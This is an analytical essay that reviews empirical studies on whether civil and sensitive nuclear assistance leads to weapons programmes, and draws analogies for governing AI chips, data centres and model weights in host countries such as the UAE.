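India and the UAE are only two cases. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) looked for a general pattern in more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received civil help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

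This evidence is hard to interpret because supplier countries don't sign agreements at random. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) concluded that suppliers choose their partners mainly for strategic reasons, such as strengthening an ally or an enemy's enemy. A country with a dangerous neighbour may therefore attract more agreements and also have more reason to want a bomb. The stronger effect among threatened countries could mean that civil help leads them to seek a bomb, or that they wanted both the help and the bomb from the start.

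More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor.

### Sensitive assistance

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) studied a much narrower category, which Kroenig called sensitive nuclear assistance. It covers help with designing or building a bomb, the supply of significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants that could produce such material. Power reactors, research reactors and scientific exchanges don't count.

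Twelve countries received sensitive nuclear assistance between 1945 and 2000. France, for example, built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design and let Israelis watch French nuclear tests. Only three of the twelve, Israel, China and Pakistan, had acquired a bomb by 2000, as had six other countries. North Korea, another recipient, tested a bomb in 2006.

Kroenig estimated each country's risk of acquiring a bomb in a given year with a hazard model. In simplified form it is

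risk = baseline risk × exp(2.093 × assistance + other factors)

where assistance is 1 for a country that has received any and 0 otherwise. Since exp(2.093) is about 8.1, assistance multiplies the risk by 8.1, an increase of 711%. The other factors include wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances.

Selection could bias this study too, because a country that asks for a reprocessing plant may already want a bomb. When Kroenig compared recipients with otherwise similar countries that had received nothing, the estimated increase in risk rose to more than 1,200%, but that comparison can't match countries on secret intentions. Kroenig addressed the problem better by separately estimating the effect among countries already pursuing a bomb, where assistance still raised the risk by 338%. Even among these countries, suppliers may have helped those most likely to succeed.

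Only three recipients succeeded, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The yes-or-no measure is also crude, because it puts Taiwan and Iraq in the same category as Israel, although Kroenig says they received little. Still, the finding held when he left out Israel, China and Pakistan one at a time, and it is easy to see why a reprocessing plant would help.

### Technical aid from the IAEA

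The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and gives developing countries technical help. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) examined whether this help contributed to weapons programmes between 1972 and 2000. They counted projects on the early stages of the fuel cycle, such as finding uranium and making fuel, and on designing and running reactors.

An average country had 0.7 of these IAEA projects under way and a 0.14% chance of having a weapons programme in a given year. With 4.1 projects, the estimated chance was 0.75%, which is still small but more than five times as high. Once Brown and Kaplow accounted for IAEA projects, agreements between individual countries no longer had a significant effect.

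A government with a secret weapons programme might ask the IAEA for this sort of help, so the programme could cause the aid. Brown and Kaplow therefore checked whether aid came first. Countries with more aid projects were somewhat more likely to start a weapons programme three years later, though this result was only marginally significant. It also doesn't rule out that some governments were planning a bomb more than three years ahead and sought aid for that reason. For countries that already had weapons programmes, earlier aid did not predict whether they would continue.

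### Power reactors

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared countries that had a power reactor running or under construction with countries that had none. Twenty-eight countries with such a reactor never pursued a bomb. Only five began building a power reactor before pursuing a bomb, and of these only Argentina had a reactor running when it began that pursuit.

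Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.20% for other countries. These percentages correspond to only about 4 starts in 780 yearly records and 11 in 5,418. When Miller allowed for wealth and industrial capacity, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 40% higher with a nuclear energy programme, but the difference was far from statistically significant. In seven of Miller's nine models, the estimated effect was negative. There are too few cases to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

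Miller argues that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder. Foreign governments watch such programmes closely. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries pursuing a bomb, analysts underestimated progress 15% of the time if the country had an energy programme and 52% of the time if it did not. Assessments of countries with energy programmes were no more accurate overall, because analysts overestimated those countries' progress much more often. Countries pursuing a bomb were more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year if they had an energy programme.

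Sanctions can hurt these countries more because most of them import their reactor fuel. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands about their nuclear programme. Most said Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its own weapons programme in the same decade, partly under a similar threat.

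Selection effects might make power reactors seem less likely to lead to nuclear weapons than they are. Countries that build them may be less interested in bombs, and a country secretly seeking a bomb may avoid power reactors because they attract attention. Miller controls for security threats and alliances but acknowledges that hidden differences in motive could remain.

### Why the results differ

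The four studies counted different kinds of help, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Only Fuhrmann's data would include CIRUS, because it was a research reactor that one country supplied to another.

| Study | Help counted | Years | Link with weapons? | Includes CIRUS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civil agreements between countries | 1950–2000 | Yes | Yes |
| Kroenig | Bomb designs, bomb material, enrichment, reprocessing | 1945–2000 | Yes, a strong one | No |
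| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA fuel-cycle and reactor projects | 1972–2000 | Yes | No |
| Miller | Power reactors running or under construction | 1954–2000 | No clear one | No |

All four results could be right if foreign nuclear assistance usually makes a bomb easier to build, but dependence on foreign suppliers offsets this effect in countries with power reactors. The evidence of proliferation risk is strongest for enrichment and reprocessing, and weakest for power stations that run on imported fuel.

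A country can also come close to having a nuclear bomb without building one. Miller cites data in which 21 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of those had nuclear energy programmes. Some of them could build a bomb fairly quickly if they decided to.

### What bomb designers know

A country that has the fissile material still has to build a bomb that works. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi wrote a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), on how much this depends on tacit knowledge. The American physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 thought that designing the bomb would be fairly easy once they had the material. Their first plans were for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, because problems such as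 casting explosives without cracks or bubbles turned out to be very hard.

In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, later said they still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. However, they also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay.

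Decades later, American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook of bomb design and given up. The designers had a reason to stress their experience, because they were resisting a ban on nuclear tests.

The history of other countries' programmes also suggests that lacking tacit knowledge slows a newcomer without stopping it. France and China built bombs without much personal contact with earlier successful teams. When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in 1995, every country's first test seemed to have worked. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was much weaker than expected. In a shorter article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

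Training a frontier model takes similar judgement, as the K2 team's trouble with batch sizes and faulty checkpoints showed. But someone who steals a finished model can run it without that judgement, whereas Fuchs could only pass on a description of a bomb.

### Counting plutonium and counting chips

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that someone might be able to make a bomb. If inspectors know how long a reactor ran and at what power, they can use a calculation like the one for CIRUS to estimate how much plutonium its fuel should contain, then check whether any is missing. This kind of check would not detect the copying of model weights, because the original file stays in place.

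Chips are easier to count than files. The number of chips at a site, their speed and the time they ran set an upper limit on how much training anyone could have done there. But the chips might have been used to answer customers' questions instead. Training methods also keep improving, so a developer can do more with the same amount of computing.

### Inspectors and remote users

A reactor makes plutonium where it stands, so inspectors know where to look. People using a data centre for dangerous work may be in another country, as when Chinese companies trained models in Johor. An inspector in the building would learn little without the tenant's records, which a tenant with trade secrets would be reluctant to share.

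Remote access can also make it easier for the supplier to keep control. A foreign company that runs a data centre can cut off a user within minutes, while a power reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already loaded. This gives the company even more leverage than the United States had over Taiwan. The supplier has much less leverage if the host owns and runs the chips, because the supplier can then only withhold future chips or rely on the export licence's conditions.

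### A threshold that doesn't move

A country that learned to build a nuclear bomb in 1974 did not have to keep up with other countries' advances, because a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki would be just as destructive today. By contrast, a country that reached the AI frontier with a single successful training run would fall behind within months. To stay near the frontier, a host needs a steady supply of chips and skilled people, which gives its suppliers some lasting influence.

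Dangerous skills are different because a model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon remains so after better models appear. Over time, more developers will be able to train a model that good, and someone may release one for free. Restricting what a host can learn would then mainly provide time to prepare defences. Miller makes a similar case for sanctions, which can delay a weapons programme until a country's leadership or security situation changes.

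### Sensitive assistance in AI

Kroenig's distinction is useful for AI because it depends on what the recipient gets, not on the project's size or cost. Barakah cost far more than a small reprocessing plant would have, but it gave the UAE much less ability to build a bomb.

| Nuclear help | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|
| A power reactor that runs on imported fuel | A foreign-run data centre that serves foreign models |
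| A research reactor under the host's control, such as CIRUS | A large stock of chips under the host's control |
| Weapons-grade material | Readable weights of a model with dangerous skills |
| Help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant | Training code, and places for the host's engineers on a frontier training team |
| A bomb design | Help with tuning a model for weapons work or cyberattacks |

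The last three rows would count as sensitive assistance, but ordinary hosting would not, as long as the weights stay protected and the developer does not share its training methods.

Chips that the host controls are the hardest case. Kroenig's definition would exclude them, as it excludes the CIRUS reactor, but India made the material for its bomb in CIRUS. It could do so because its own engineers ran the reactor and knew how to reprocess the fuel. Chips likewise matter most in a country that already has people who can train models. The UAE has such people, so the chips G42 controls there probably deserve closer attention than those Microsoft runs.

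An AI version of the gold standard might require a host to promise not to train models above a certain size. This would be much harder to accept than the UAE's nuclear promise. The UAE lost little by giving up enrichment, because it could buy fuel from several countries, but giving up training would mean abandoning the K2 models and relying on foreign developers. Miller opposes demanding the gold standard even for reactors, because customers can buy from suppliers, such as Russia, that don't require it. A country that refused the AI version could start from a free Chinese model.
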